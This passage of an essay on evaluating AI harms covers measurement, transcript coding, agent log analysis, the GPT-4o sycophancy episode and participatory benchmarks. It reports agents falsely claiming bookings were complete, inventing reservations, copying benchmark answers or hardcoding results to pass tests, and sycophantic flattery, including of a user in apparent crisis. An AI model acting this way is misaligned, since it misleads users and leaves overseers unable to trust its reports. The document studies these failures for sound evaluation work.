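- Almost all the measures give a snapshot. Apart from a few on energy and emissions, none of the papers discussed long-term monitoring.
- About 17% rely on people's perceptions, such as how much they trust a system, and it is often unclear which harm these reveal. Someone can trust a system that serves them badly.

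The second gap, between what a model outputs and how it affects people, is the most serious. HONEST, for instance, measures the share of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. This is a useful warning sign, but it does not measure who read the sentences or what effect they had. A developer who halves the score has reduced a hazard but can only presume that the harm fell too.

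The study's database searches covered papers only up to August 2023, so it largely predates research on chatbots. It included computing papers that propose measures, but excluded qualitative studies and companies' internal tests. Classifying a measure also involves judgement. Two researchers independently coded the first 100 measures, but the lead author coded most of the rest, consulting a colleague where necessary. Some coding mistakes would not change the broad pattern. But that pattern reflects what computing researchers have proposed to measure, so it does not show which harms developers neglect in practice.

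*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) notes that researchers have identified hundreds of specific harms, but benchmarks usually refer only to broad categories. A benchmark for "representational harm" could therefore reassure readers while omitting the harm that most concerns a particular community.

### The case for measuring more

One response to these gaps is to develop more and better measures. The argument has four premises:

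1. People can connect even a vague concept, such as demeaning language, to things they can observe.
2. If evaluators write down that connection, other people can challenge it.
3. Evaluators can then build a measure and check whether it captures the concept.
4. Developers and regulators tend to ignore harms that nobody measures.

Wallach and colleagues advise evaluators to define a concept before measuring it. For demeaning language, the definition might list patterns such as comparing a social group to an animal, an object or a disease. Trained readers then count each pattern in a chatbot's answers, and the evaluator adds up the counts. If users' complaints do not rise with the total, the definition or the counting may be flawed.

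*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measures flattery, a vague-sounding concept, using a questionnaire with separate scores for uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People scored chatbots designed to flatter more than two standard deviations higher than chatbots designed not to. This shows that people can recognise obvious flattery, but it is weaker evidence that they will recognise subtle flattery, especially when they enjoy it.

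The fourth premise is stronger than anything Wallach and colleagues claim. They come closest to it when they warn that selecting some social groups for a test gives the others a lower priority. Other researchers are more explicit about the role of numbers in policy. Rampisela and colleagues regret that metrics are often missing from policy discussions, and want experts and officials to choose suitable ones together. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, combine the severity and frequency of different harms into indices to help set priorities. Using a repository of AI incidents, they found the highest values for environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms. But such a repository is likely to miss harms that accumulate without any incident, so the indices could give those harms a low priority only because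 they went unrecorded.

Harms that no one measures probably tend to be overlooked, but there are exceptions. Gasiola and colleagues observe that the EU has never published a specific method for calculating risk under the AI Act. European lawmakers still banned emotion recognition at work.

### The case against a common score

Critics of quantification accept that measurement is often useful. Their argument is about harms of different kinds:

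1. Some harms have no common unit.
2. Without a common unit, a total score for different harms is arbitrary.
3. Scoring harms changes which ones people attend to.

They conclude that evaluators should describe some harms and judge them separately, instead of adding them to a score.

When the European Commission assessed the likely effects of the AI Act, it said it could not put a monetary value on effects on fundamental rights, which supports the first premise. The freedom to criticise one's employer, for example, is hard to price in euros. One objection is that courts do put prices on rights. In a case that Gasiola and colleagues cite, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. A critic can reply that this money compensates for a past breach and does not mean that the Commission could fairly buy the right to transfer everyone's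 data for €400 each.

A better objection is that harms can be ranked without a common unit. Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking which of two interferences with a right is worse, as courts already do when rights conflict. This works well for comparing single harms, but not for adding them up. If system X causes twelve minor harms and system Y causes one serious harm, ranking can show that Y's harm is worse than any one of X's, but not whether it is worse than all twelve combined.

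| Scale | Minor | Moderate | Serious | Total for X | Total for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Tenfold steps | 1 | 10 | 100 | 12 | 100 |

Both scales put the harms in the same order, but system X looks worse on one and system Y on the other. People who agree on how the harms rank can therefore disagree about which system to ban. A simple count of demeaning statements has the same problem, because it gives calling a disabled person "inspirational" the same weight as comparing an ethnic group to a disease. Wallach and colleagues' method exposes the choice of weights and lets people object to it. This is an advantage over a score with hidden weights, but it does not determine which weights to use.

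The third premise is partly a claim about psychology. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* notes that people may accept very different levels of risk depending on whether it is measured by quality of life or lives lost. Rismani and colleagues also warn that focusing on a few familiar hazards can narrow people's priorities. Neither paper tests this experimentally, so the premise is plausible but not well established.

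Scoring also gives companies a reason to influence the score, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". For example, if a company estimates the probability of a harm by counting past cases, it can keep the estimate at zero by collecting little data. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would make this harder but would not help with a harm that the company has left off its list of harms.

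Supporters of measurement have a strong reply to the third premise. Refusing to score a harm also affects how much attention readers give it. If a report gives accuracy to one decimal place and mentions dignity in a footnote, most readers will remember the accuracy. Wallach and colleagues add that measurement can include qualitative methods, and they count the consequences of measuring among the things evaluators should examine. For instance, someone who uses a count of demeaning statements to filter a chatbot's answers might block advice to people who want to write about their own experience of discrimination.

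The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because much of the critics' case is against combining different harms into a total, not against counting each one. An evaluator can count how often a chatbot sides with users who are in the wrong without deciding how many such answers equal one breach of privacy. Gasiola and colleagues' "severity-first" approach also avoids some of this difficulty. A regulator first decides whether a possible harm is severe enough to rule out a use, and only then considers probabilities. The regulator must still judge severity, but many small benefits cannot outweigh a harm already judged too severe.

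Religious texts remain a hard case for measurement. Researchers could survey a community and find that 95% of its members do not mind the use of their scripture as test data, while 5% consider it a desecration. Both figures would be useful, but they would not settle whether the researchers may use the text. That depends on whose consent they need, and the 95% may have no right to consent on behalf of the rest.

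## Qualitative evaluation

Qualitative evaluation is the systematic study of what a system does and what it means to people, through observation, reading and interviews. A survey can show that 5% of a community objects to the use of its scripture as test data, but a researcher has to talk to people to learn why they object and whether anything would change their minds. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025) argues that scores alone cannot measure how well AI images represent a culture, and that evaluators also need interpretive methods. The same methods help with more ordinary questions, such as what a refund agent tells customers when it gets stuck.

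### Anecdotes, ratings and rubrics

A customer's online post saying that a shop's refund agent lied to her is an anecdote. It may be true and important, but readers can't tell what she left out or how other conversations went. An evaluator can turn it into evidence by getting the transcript, reading other transcripts chosen by a stated method, and looking for cases that don't fit the complaint.

Ratings on a scale also come from people, but a score of 2 out of 5 does not explain what went wrong. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. One, who worked on legal research software, found thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of little use because a legal answer can go wrong in several specific ways. Some teams add a menu of likely reasons for dissatisfaction, which helps only if the team has thought of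 the right reasons.

A model with a rubric can explain its grades, but someone has to choose the criteria first, and qualitative work helps to find them. A participant from an educational platform noted what seemed good or bad in the system's outputs and gradually turned the notes into a list of criteria for a model to apply. The model was most useful when it identified specific weak passages, and a person still made the decision.

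### Testing, interviewing and observing

In open-ended testing, an expert uses the system without a script. The tester begins with requests a real user might make and moves on to harder or stranger ones. When an answer seems wrong, the tester saves it, writes down the problem, and rewords the request to see whether the problem comes back. Twelve of van der Maden and colleagues' participants started with a looser version called a vibe check. Some vibe checks are quite disciplined. For example, a participant building a creative writing assistant ran similar prompts for different characters, asked whether each answer sounded like a real person speaking, and recorded scores out of ten in a spreadsheet.

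Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers about informal testing of AI models. Of these, 82% had tested models on their own tasks, and 86% had come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Nearly all were technical people recruited through social media, so the figures are weak evidence about the general public.

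The researchers also tried to automate the practice. A language model rewrote coding problems to suit an imagined user, and a judge model compared two models' answers from that user's point of view. For an imagined beginner, one model won 3% of comparisons on the original problems and 77% on the rewritten ones. Rewording the problems without tailoring them to the user barely changed the result. This suggests the best model depends on the user, but no real beginners took part.

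Interviews show how people understand a system and what they do with its answers. The interviewer prepares topics, tries them out on a few people, and then follows up on whatever each participant brings up. Van der Maden and colleagues tested their questions on two researchers, recorded interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, and stopped when new participants added little. But people forget details and make their experiences sound neater than they were. To study harms that build up over weeks, an evaluator can ask users to write a short diary entry after each session and then interview them about the entries. Keeping a diary may change how someone uses a system, and the people who stop writing may be the worst affected.

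An evaluator can also watch people use a system and ask them to think aloud. A participant who worked on a voice interface for cars described sessions in which the system did something only roughly related to the request. The engineers called it a bug, but the user was delighted and thought it had done exactly what they wanted, a reaction that a log of the system's actions would have missed.

### Coding 40 transcripts

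Close reading becomes more systematic when readers attach defined labels to what they read, which is called coding. Suppose the shop wants to know whether its refund agent misleads customers. The steps below draw on *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations.

1. Sample. The evaluator draws 40 conversations at random from the past month.
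2. Note what happens. The evaluator reads each one and writes short, factual notes, such as "Said it had sent the refund; the database shows none."
3. Group the notes into codes. That note, "gave the wrong deadline" and "left out the right to appeal" could all come under the code "user misled".
4. Write a definition, with examples of what does and doesn't count. Here, the agent misleads a customer if it gives her a false belief about her claim that could affect what she does next.
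5. Have a second person code the same transcripts, using the definition but without seeing the first person's labels.
6. Compare the labels, discuss the differences and revise the definition.

In this invented case, the two coders produce the following results.

| | Second coder: misled | Second coder: not misled |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: misled | 12 | 4 |
| First coder: not misled | 4 | 20 |

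They agree on 32 of 40 transcripts, or 80%. But two people who labelled at random would also agree fairly often, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Each coder chose "misled" for 16 transcripts, or 40%. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would have said "misled" 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and "not misled" 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so they would have agreed 52% of the time. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

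- Kappa = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

By a common rule of thumb, this is moderate agreement. It is good enough to show the problem exists, but I would not use these labels to decide which of two similar agents misleads fewer people. Kappa also depends on how common the code is. If the coders had agreed on 32 cases, all "not misled", and each had chosen "misled" in four of the eight cases where they disagreed, they would still have agreed 80% of the time, but kappa would have been about −0.11. Evaluators should therefore publish the table as well as kappa.

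The eight disagreements are probably the most informative transcripts. In several, the agent might have said a refund was "on its way" when it had only passed the request to a colleague, and the coders might disagree about whether this is false or just a normal way to talk. They could decide to label the statement misleading if the colleague might still refuse. They would then have to recode all 40 transcripts, since the new rule could change labels they had agreed on. They should still report the original kappa, because agreement after a discussion is almost guaranteed. They should then test the new definition on fresh transcripts.

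Van der Maden and colleagues coded their interviews in a similar way. Two of them separately coded three interviews and then agreed on a shared codebook, which went through four versions. In the process, they merged "organizational tradeoffs" with "organizational tension" and had to decide how "context-specificity" differed from "domain-specificity". Coders often disagree in this way because a concept is vague rather than because someone was careless.

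### What 40 transcripts cannot show

Suppose the coders agree that 17 of the 40 customers were misled. The best estimate of the rate is 42.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 58%.

If two careful readers find no misled customers in 40 random transcripts, the true rate could still be about 7%. With a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)^40, which falls to 5% when p is 7.2%. A shop with 100,000 conversations a year could therefore be misleading customers in about 7,000 of them. To bring the upper limit below 1%, the readers would have to read 299 transcripts without finding a case.

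Random samples are also inefficient for finding rare faults. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading runs that barely passed or failed, runs with error messages, and successes with suspiciously few steps, which may indicate a shortcut. Reading these runs finds more problems per hour, but the share of bad transcripts among them can't be used to estimate the overall share. Dubois and colleagues warn that exploration alone is not rigorous evidence.

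The transcript does not show whether the customer believed the agent or gave up a valid claim. Both coders could also agree perfectly and still be wrong about the law on refunds. Even when they are right, the shop may not know what to fix, because the fault could lie in its instructions, the search tool or the model. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap, and found it among teams with plenty of evaluation data.

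Language models can read far more transcripts than people can. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) describes several efforts to scale up qualitative research in this way, and *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) surveys automated ways to find patterns in agents' records. People still need to read some transcripts first. When Dubois and colleagues suspected that models were refusing parts of a cybersecurity test, they searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". The search missed many refusals because some models avoided the task without saying so. After reading more transcripts, they defined four categories, including indirect refusal, and had a model apply them.

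They advise evaluators to make the model quote the passage it relies on, and to include transcripts the model did not flag when people check its labels. A forum post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, adds that agreement between the tested model and the models grading it may only reflect shared assumptions if they come from the same family.

### What readers found in agents' logs

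The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes jointly tested agents on office work and found that they often leaked data. In a qualitative review, people read about 10% of the runs and then searched others for the odd behaviour they had found.

In one run, an agent had to book flights. It clicked the "Pay" button and, without looking at the resulting page, said it could see a payment confirmation. The browser still showed the payment form. The agent clicked again, claimed to see the reservation details, added two flights to the user's calendar and reported that the booking was complete. An automated judge can catch this kind of failure, as the institutes' judge did when an agent falsely claimed to have attached a staff handbook. But a grade of "fail" doesn't show that the user's calendar now lists two flights that were never booked.

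Baek and colleagues also found faults in the test. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the language model that played the user started acting as the assistant, though this did not seem to affect the scores. In a more serious case, an agent admitted that it could not find a booking confirmation. The simulated user then made up a confirmation number, flight times and a price, and the agent continued the task using them. Another agent could not open the booking site, reasoned that it must be in a test environment, and invented a reservation.

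The human readers sometimes disagreed with the automated judge about what counted as safe. One agent was supposed to summarise software issues without revealing sensitive data, but it read only their titles. The judge credited the agent with protecting the data, while the human reader marked the criterion as not applicable, which fits the institutes' rule for agents that never reach the risky step. Baek and colleagues give few counts for these behaviours, so their review shows that such faults happen but not how often.

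For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, then used a language model with rubrics to examine 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks. In eight cases, an agent had found the benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task. In other cases, agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Agents ran into an obstacle in the test environment, such as a crashing browser, in about 40% of failed tasks.

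Some faults were much worse than the score implied. Agents booked flights with the wrong credit card, and web benchmarks give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's card details. Kapoor and colleagues also found that a ready-made agent supplied with τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, had some of the benchmark's test items in its instructions, so they had to discard runs they had already paid for. People checked the precision of the model that read the transcripts, but not its recall.

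In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the airline part of τ-bench with 13 models and found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. Nine tasks contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without these tasks, the average share of tasks that agents completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that agents almost never succeeded consistently on the removed tasks. The researchers started their search for errors with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so a large rise was likely. This approach is also less likely to find tasks that are too easy to pass.

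They then looked at 13 valid tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores overall, but customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy about four times as often as Gemini. An airline choosing between them would want to know this, although both models are now old.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that even better benchmarks would not make reading logs unnecessary, because nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. They also respond to the objection that a model with a rubric is just one more automated grader. They say that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, and that reading existing logs costs less than running more tests. This response is convincing for plain facts, such as whether an agent looked up the answer, but less so for judgements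 on which careful people disagree.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In these cases, readers mostly explained or corrected a score after the test. In April 2025, however, OpenAI's testers raised a concern before a release, and the company had to decide whether to act on it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI ran automated tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding, checked safety, and had experienced staff talk to the model. It then ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users.

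*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that several candidate versions of ChatGPT did well on tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day. The rate at which people returned had become an important measure at OpenAI.

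The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was too likely to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly, and the team set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. The difference between the two accounts matters because a warning about flattery would have been much easier to investigate than a vague sense that something was off.

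OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its published guidelines for the model prohibited sycophancy and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI decided to launch the update because users in the A/B tests liked it. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day.

Users soon complained. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes ChatGPT praising a user for speaking the truth after the user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

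OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had combined badly. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was also sycophantic, and that the company kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but they do not attribute these to HH, which was public for only a few days.

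### When a warning should outweigh good numbers

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the testers. I agree, mainly because the test results were consistent with the testers' judgment. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. The A/B tests measured what users liked, and Cheng and colleagues later found that people rate flattering answers more highly. The update would therefore probably have done well in A/B tests whether it was more helpful or just more flattering. If the testers had felt that the model was worse at algebra while its algebra scores rose, OpenAI would have had good reason to trust the scores.

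This argument may owe something to hindsight, since people remember the warnings that came true and forget the rest. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) points out that odd-feeling models are common and that testers can talk themselves into thinking a model is good or bad. He is sympathetic to OpenAI, whose staff had many favourable measurements and one hard-to-define concern. But he also quotes Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, as saying that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right because the company is measuring the wrong thing. That is too strong as a general rule, since it would let any anecdote override any measurement.

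False alarms are a more serious objection. Suppose that 5 of every 100 updates have a serious fault that the metrics miss. Testers raise concerns about 4 of these, but also about 19 of the 95 sound updates. Only 4 of their 23 warnings, or 17%, are justified. A company that cancelled every update its testers raised concerns about would lose 19 sound updates to stop 4 faulty ones.

A company that only paused to investigate would delay 19 sound updates to catch 4 bad ones. This is worth doing if one bad release is more than 4.75 times as bad as one needless delay. For a product that 500 million people used each week, delaying a routine update by a few days seems minor compared with a bad release. OpenAI has not published the real figures for its testers. Any laboratory could collect such figures by recording each warning before release and checking later whether it was right, which would also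 address hindsight bias.

A report that a model seems "slightly off" is too vague to act on directly, but it can start an investigation. OpenAI could have asked its testers for the conversations that bothered them and had other people compare the old and new versions without knowing which was which. If those people noticed the same problem, staff could have labeled the problems in the transcripts and written a quick test for them. OpenAI describes the decision as a choice between launching the update and withholding it based only on subjective impressions. A week of this work would have given it better evidence for either choice.

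It is also unclear whose taste should count. OpenAI describes its testers as experienced model designers, and such a group could block a change that many users would be right to want. Their objections are a good reason to examine an update more closely, but a weaker reason to cancel it permanently.

### What laboratories changed

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

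In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them. Some evidence suggests that the product improved. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model that August, was less flattering, and Stanford psychiatrists who compared the two found the new model better at recognising mental health problems. It still failed to detect harmful patterns over long conversations. Commercial pressure also remained. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

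Laboratories now publish some qualitative findings next to their scores, as Anthropic does in its system cards, which are reports on new models. Anthropic included sycophancy in its pre-release assessment of Claude Opus 4.5. It noted a tendency towards over-elaborate refusals in Claude Opus 4.8, and reported that Claude Opus 5 gave longer and more detailed answers than it should have in some conversations about reducing harm. Developers would not have learned about any of these habits from a pass rate. But the reports cover models that Anthropic released, so they do not show how often a qualitative concern stops or delays a release.

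Companies can also use qualitative evidence to clear a model. According to a forum post, *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on Anthropic's tests of autonomy that the tests could no longer rule out a higher level of risk. The company's decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on qualitative impressions. People who work with a model every day may well notice things that a benchmark misses, but qualitative evidence is better suited to finding a problem than to ruling one out. One clear transcript can prove that a model misleads people, whereas 16 employees who saw nothing worrying cannot rule out a rare fault, just as two coders could not after reading 40 transcripts.

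## Evaluation with the people affected

The testers who doubted the GPT-4o update and the 16 employees who helped clear Claude Opus 4.6 all worked for the company whose model they were judging. The customers, patients and benefit claimants affected by a system's decisions rarely take part in its evaluation.

### Stakeholders and their roles

A system's stakeholders are the people who use it (direct stakeholders) and the people it affects who don't use it (indirect stakeholders). In the complaints example, the complaint handlers are direct stakeholders, and the customers whose messages the software sorts are indirect ones. Indirect stakeholders are harder to reach because they don't leave ratings and may not know the system exists.

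According to Mohammad, the stakeholders of an AI task include lawmakers, society at large and the people whose data a system uses. Evaluators can't consult all of them about every system, so it seems sensible to begin with the people who have the most to lose.

Developers use the word "participation" for at least three roles, which differ greatly in power. The examples concern the online shop's refund agent.

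| Role | What participants can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Being asked | Report experiences and opinions, which the developer may ignore | Customers tell the shop that refusals are hard to understand |
| Helping to set the success criteria | Change what counts as a pass | Customers and staff decide that an unexplained refusal is a failure, even if it is correct |
| Having power to stop the system | Prevent or end its use | A customer panel can suspend the agent |

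### Two arguments for involvement

One argument is about knowledge:

1. An evaluation mostly detects the harms its designers thought to look for.
2. The people affected know of some harms that the designers do not.
3. They will describe these harms if someone asks them properly.

If all three hold, designers who ask will test for more of the harms that matter. The other argument is about standing:

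1. A success criterion helps to determine who benefits from a system and who bears its burdens.
2. People who bear the burdens of a decision have a claim to a say in it.

On this argument, the people affected deserve a say in what counts as success, even if they know nothing that the developer doesn't. The hospital software that used cost as a proxy for need is good evidence for the first premise. The second premise needs a limit, because almost everyone can claim that a decision affects them. A welfare-fraud model, for example, affects honest claimants, dishonest claimants and taxpayers, and they cannot all make the final decision.

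The two arguments can support different designs. An evaluator who wants knowledge should look for people with long experience of the harm, and a dozen may be enough. Experts who work with those people may do nearly as well, and the developer only has to listen. An evaluator who is concerned with standing has to choose participants fairly and give them some influence over the decision, and experts cannot take their place. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) draws a similar distinction for the written principles that guide some chatbots, which developers could derive from ethical theory or obtain by asking everyone affected. It also warns that training on human ratings is a technique and does not settle whose values should count, since someone still has to choose the raters.

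*Chain of Alignment* (2024) is closer to the second design. In two online dialogues, a representative sample of the American public discussed how a chatbot should handle mental health. Participants submitted more than 1,000 statements about good outcomes, bad outcomes and limits on how the chatbot should pursue them. The researchers looked for statements supported across ages, religions, political parties and other groups. They used software to predict the votes participants had not cast, which makes the process manageable but weakens the claim that each person had a say. A representative sample can also miss rare experiences. If 1 person in 200 has been through a particular kind of crisis, a sample of 1,000 will include about five of them, and their warnings may never win broad support.

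### What laypeople worry about

The knowledge argument depends on whether outsiders raise different concerns. Karamolegkou and colleagues compared their 1,580 ethics statements from papers on language technology with a survey of 200 people, most of them aged between 20 and 40. The survey began with an open question about ethical concerns, so that the researchers' categories would not influence the first answers. Participants then rated how much they worried about the topics most common in the papers, such as bias and privacy, and could add further concerns.

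About a quarter of the participants from outside the field mentioned unemployment, whereas it appeared in 10 of the 1,580 statements (0.6%). Laypeople also raised isolation, dependence on AI, the loss of creativity and the falling value of qualifications. On the rating scales, both groups were about equally worried about bias and misinformation, but professionals were more concerned about the environment.

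The comparison with papers is a little unfair to researchers. An ethics statement covers one piece of work, so someone who has improved a parsing method may worry about unemployment but see no reason to mention it there. The comparison within the survey is more convincing because everyone answered the same questions. Professionals mostly named concerns that the papers already covered, while many of the laypeople's concerns were new. The survey recruited participants online and did not record where they lived, so the percentages may not hold for the general public.

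To give evaluators something to test, someone has to ask people about a particular system and turn their answers into test items or criteria. A general fear of unemployment is not specific enough to test.

### WinoQueer, a test set built from a survey

For *WinoQueer*, a benchmark of stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) asked 295 English-speaking LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes had harmed them personally. Earlier stereotype benchmarks had relied on workers or volunteers from the general public. The researchers drew 182 descriptions from the answers and combined them with 11 sentence templates, 60 names, three sets of pronouns and terms for nine identity groups to produce 45,540 pairs of sentences.

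One sentence in each pair applies a stereotype to queer people, such as "LGBTQ people are sinful", and the other applies it to straight or cisgender people. The score is the percentage of pairs in which a language model assigns a higher probability to the sentence about queer people, so a model with no preference would score 50. The 20 models averaged 66.5, with scores from 55.8 to 79.8.

Because participants had described stereotypes about specific identities, the researchers could also report results for each group. One version of BERT, an early language model, scored 64.4 overall, but 91.7 for transgender people and 27.3 for pansexual people. A benchmark that treated the whole community as one group would have hidden this difference.

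The researchers then trained 16 of the models further on either news articles about LGBTQ+ issues or tweets, many of them by members of the community. The average score fell from 66.5 to 57.2 with the news and to 49.5 with the tweets. Felkner and colleagues conclude that direct input from the community is especially valuable. But the average of 49.5 overstates the improvement, because half of the models ended up below 50, one of them at 36.7, and their scores offset those above 50. The average distance from 50 was 7.5 points after training on tweets and 9.2 after training on news, a much smaller advantage for tweets. Tweets also differ from news in length and style, so even this advantage may not be due to who wrote them.

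Felkner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows what a score below 50 means and that a low score does not show that stereotypes are absent. The participants were mostly American, and older, Black, Hispanic and Native American people were under-represented. The models tested are small by today's standards. The method will stay useful for longer than the results because another community could run the same kind of survey. Its members would describe the harms, but in this design the researchers still decide which answers to use and how to score them.

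### STELA, rules from focus groups

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) used group discussions to find out how people wanted chatbots to answer delicate questions, which a list of stereotypes cannot show. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, held eight online focus groups with 44 Americans between December 2022 and March 2023. Two groups consisted of women, two of Latino, two of African American and two of Southeast Asian participants.

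Experts on hateful speech listed themes relevant to each community, and a language model generated conversations on those themes. The researchers picked ambiguous conversations rather than plainly toxic or harmless ones. Participants rated how appropriate each chatbot's answers were, discussed them for 90 minutes with a moderator, and rated them again. Two researchers turned the comments into 38 rules, which outside experts checked against what participants had said.

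In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship. The chatbot says the user is probably eligible, then says they are not after learning that they have worked as a software engineer for five years. Participants objected that the chatbot had jumped to a conclusion and might discourage someone from applying. Comments like these led to a rule against assuming anything about users that they have not stated.

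Bergman and colleagues compared their rules with those that developers had written for three chatbots. The table gives the share of each set that fell into each main category.

| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Impartiality | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpfulness | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Humility | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
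| Accuracy | 10.6% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Respect for human rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

An evaluator who based a rubric on the STELA rules would penalise the scholarship answer for its unfounded certainty, but one who mainly checked for harmful content might pass it.

The table doesn't prove that these communities care less about harm than developers do. The researchers had removed the most toxic conversations to protect participants, who then had less reason to ask for rules against toxic answers. Participants also saw no conversations about weapons or an AI takeover. The number of rules in a category is a poor measure of its importance, since one rule against helping with violence may matter more than five about tone.

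Participants supplied reasons and examples but did not write the rules or try to reach a consensus, and Bergman and colleagues describe the process as neither fully deliberative nor fully participatory. It falls somewhere between consulting participants and having them help set the criteria.

### HealthBench, rubrics written by doctors

Experts can also write the criteria. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 doctors from 60 countries helped develop HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, and doctors wrote the rubrics for grading the answers. The leading models doubled their average scores within a year. But their worst-case scores were about a third lower, and they remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

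Experts are useful here because a doctor is likely to notice that an answer has missed a brain haemorrhage, while a patient with a severe headache may not. But doctors are less able to judge whether an answer frightened the patient, or whether someone without a car or sick pay could follow the advice. In the British trial described earlier, people using language models named relevant conditions far less often than the models did alone, and a rubric for the model's answers cannot measure that difference.

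Expert rubrics also do little to answer the argument that people who bear a risk should have a say in how much of it is acceptable. Patients bear most of the risk of bad medical advice, and a doctor's knowledge of that risk does not give them a say. For a health benchmark, doctors could write the criteria for medical safety and patients could add criteria for what makes advice usable.

### Does participation change an evaluation's result?

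A direct test would have two teams evaluate the same system, one with the people affected and one without. It would then check which evaluation better predicted the harms that followed. WinoQueer has no comparable version written by outsiders. Bergman and colleagues compared sets of rules but did not test models against them, and they say it is not yet known whether community rules reduce harm better than developers' rules.

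Two studies from 2025, both described earlier, provide narrower evidence. In the study of emotions in social media posts, readers who resembled the writers matched the writers' labels only slightly better than other readers did, and both groups matched them poorly. Using the writers' labels therefore changed the reference answers far more than choosing similar readers did. In the study of African American Vernacular English, labels from outsiders would probably have hidden some of the models' false alarms.

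These studies show that involving the people affected can change a score, but not that it made anyone better off. In both, participants only labelled text for a test that researchers had designed.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a formal body represented the people affected. When someone applies for welfare there, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can refer the application to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home without warning. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening.

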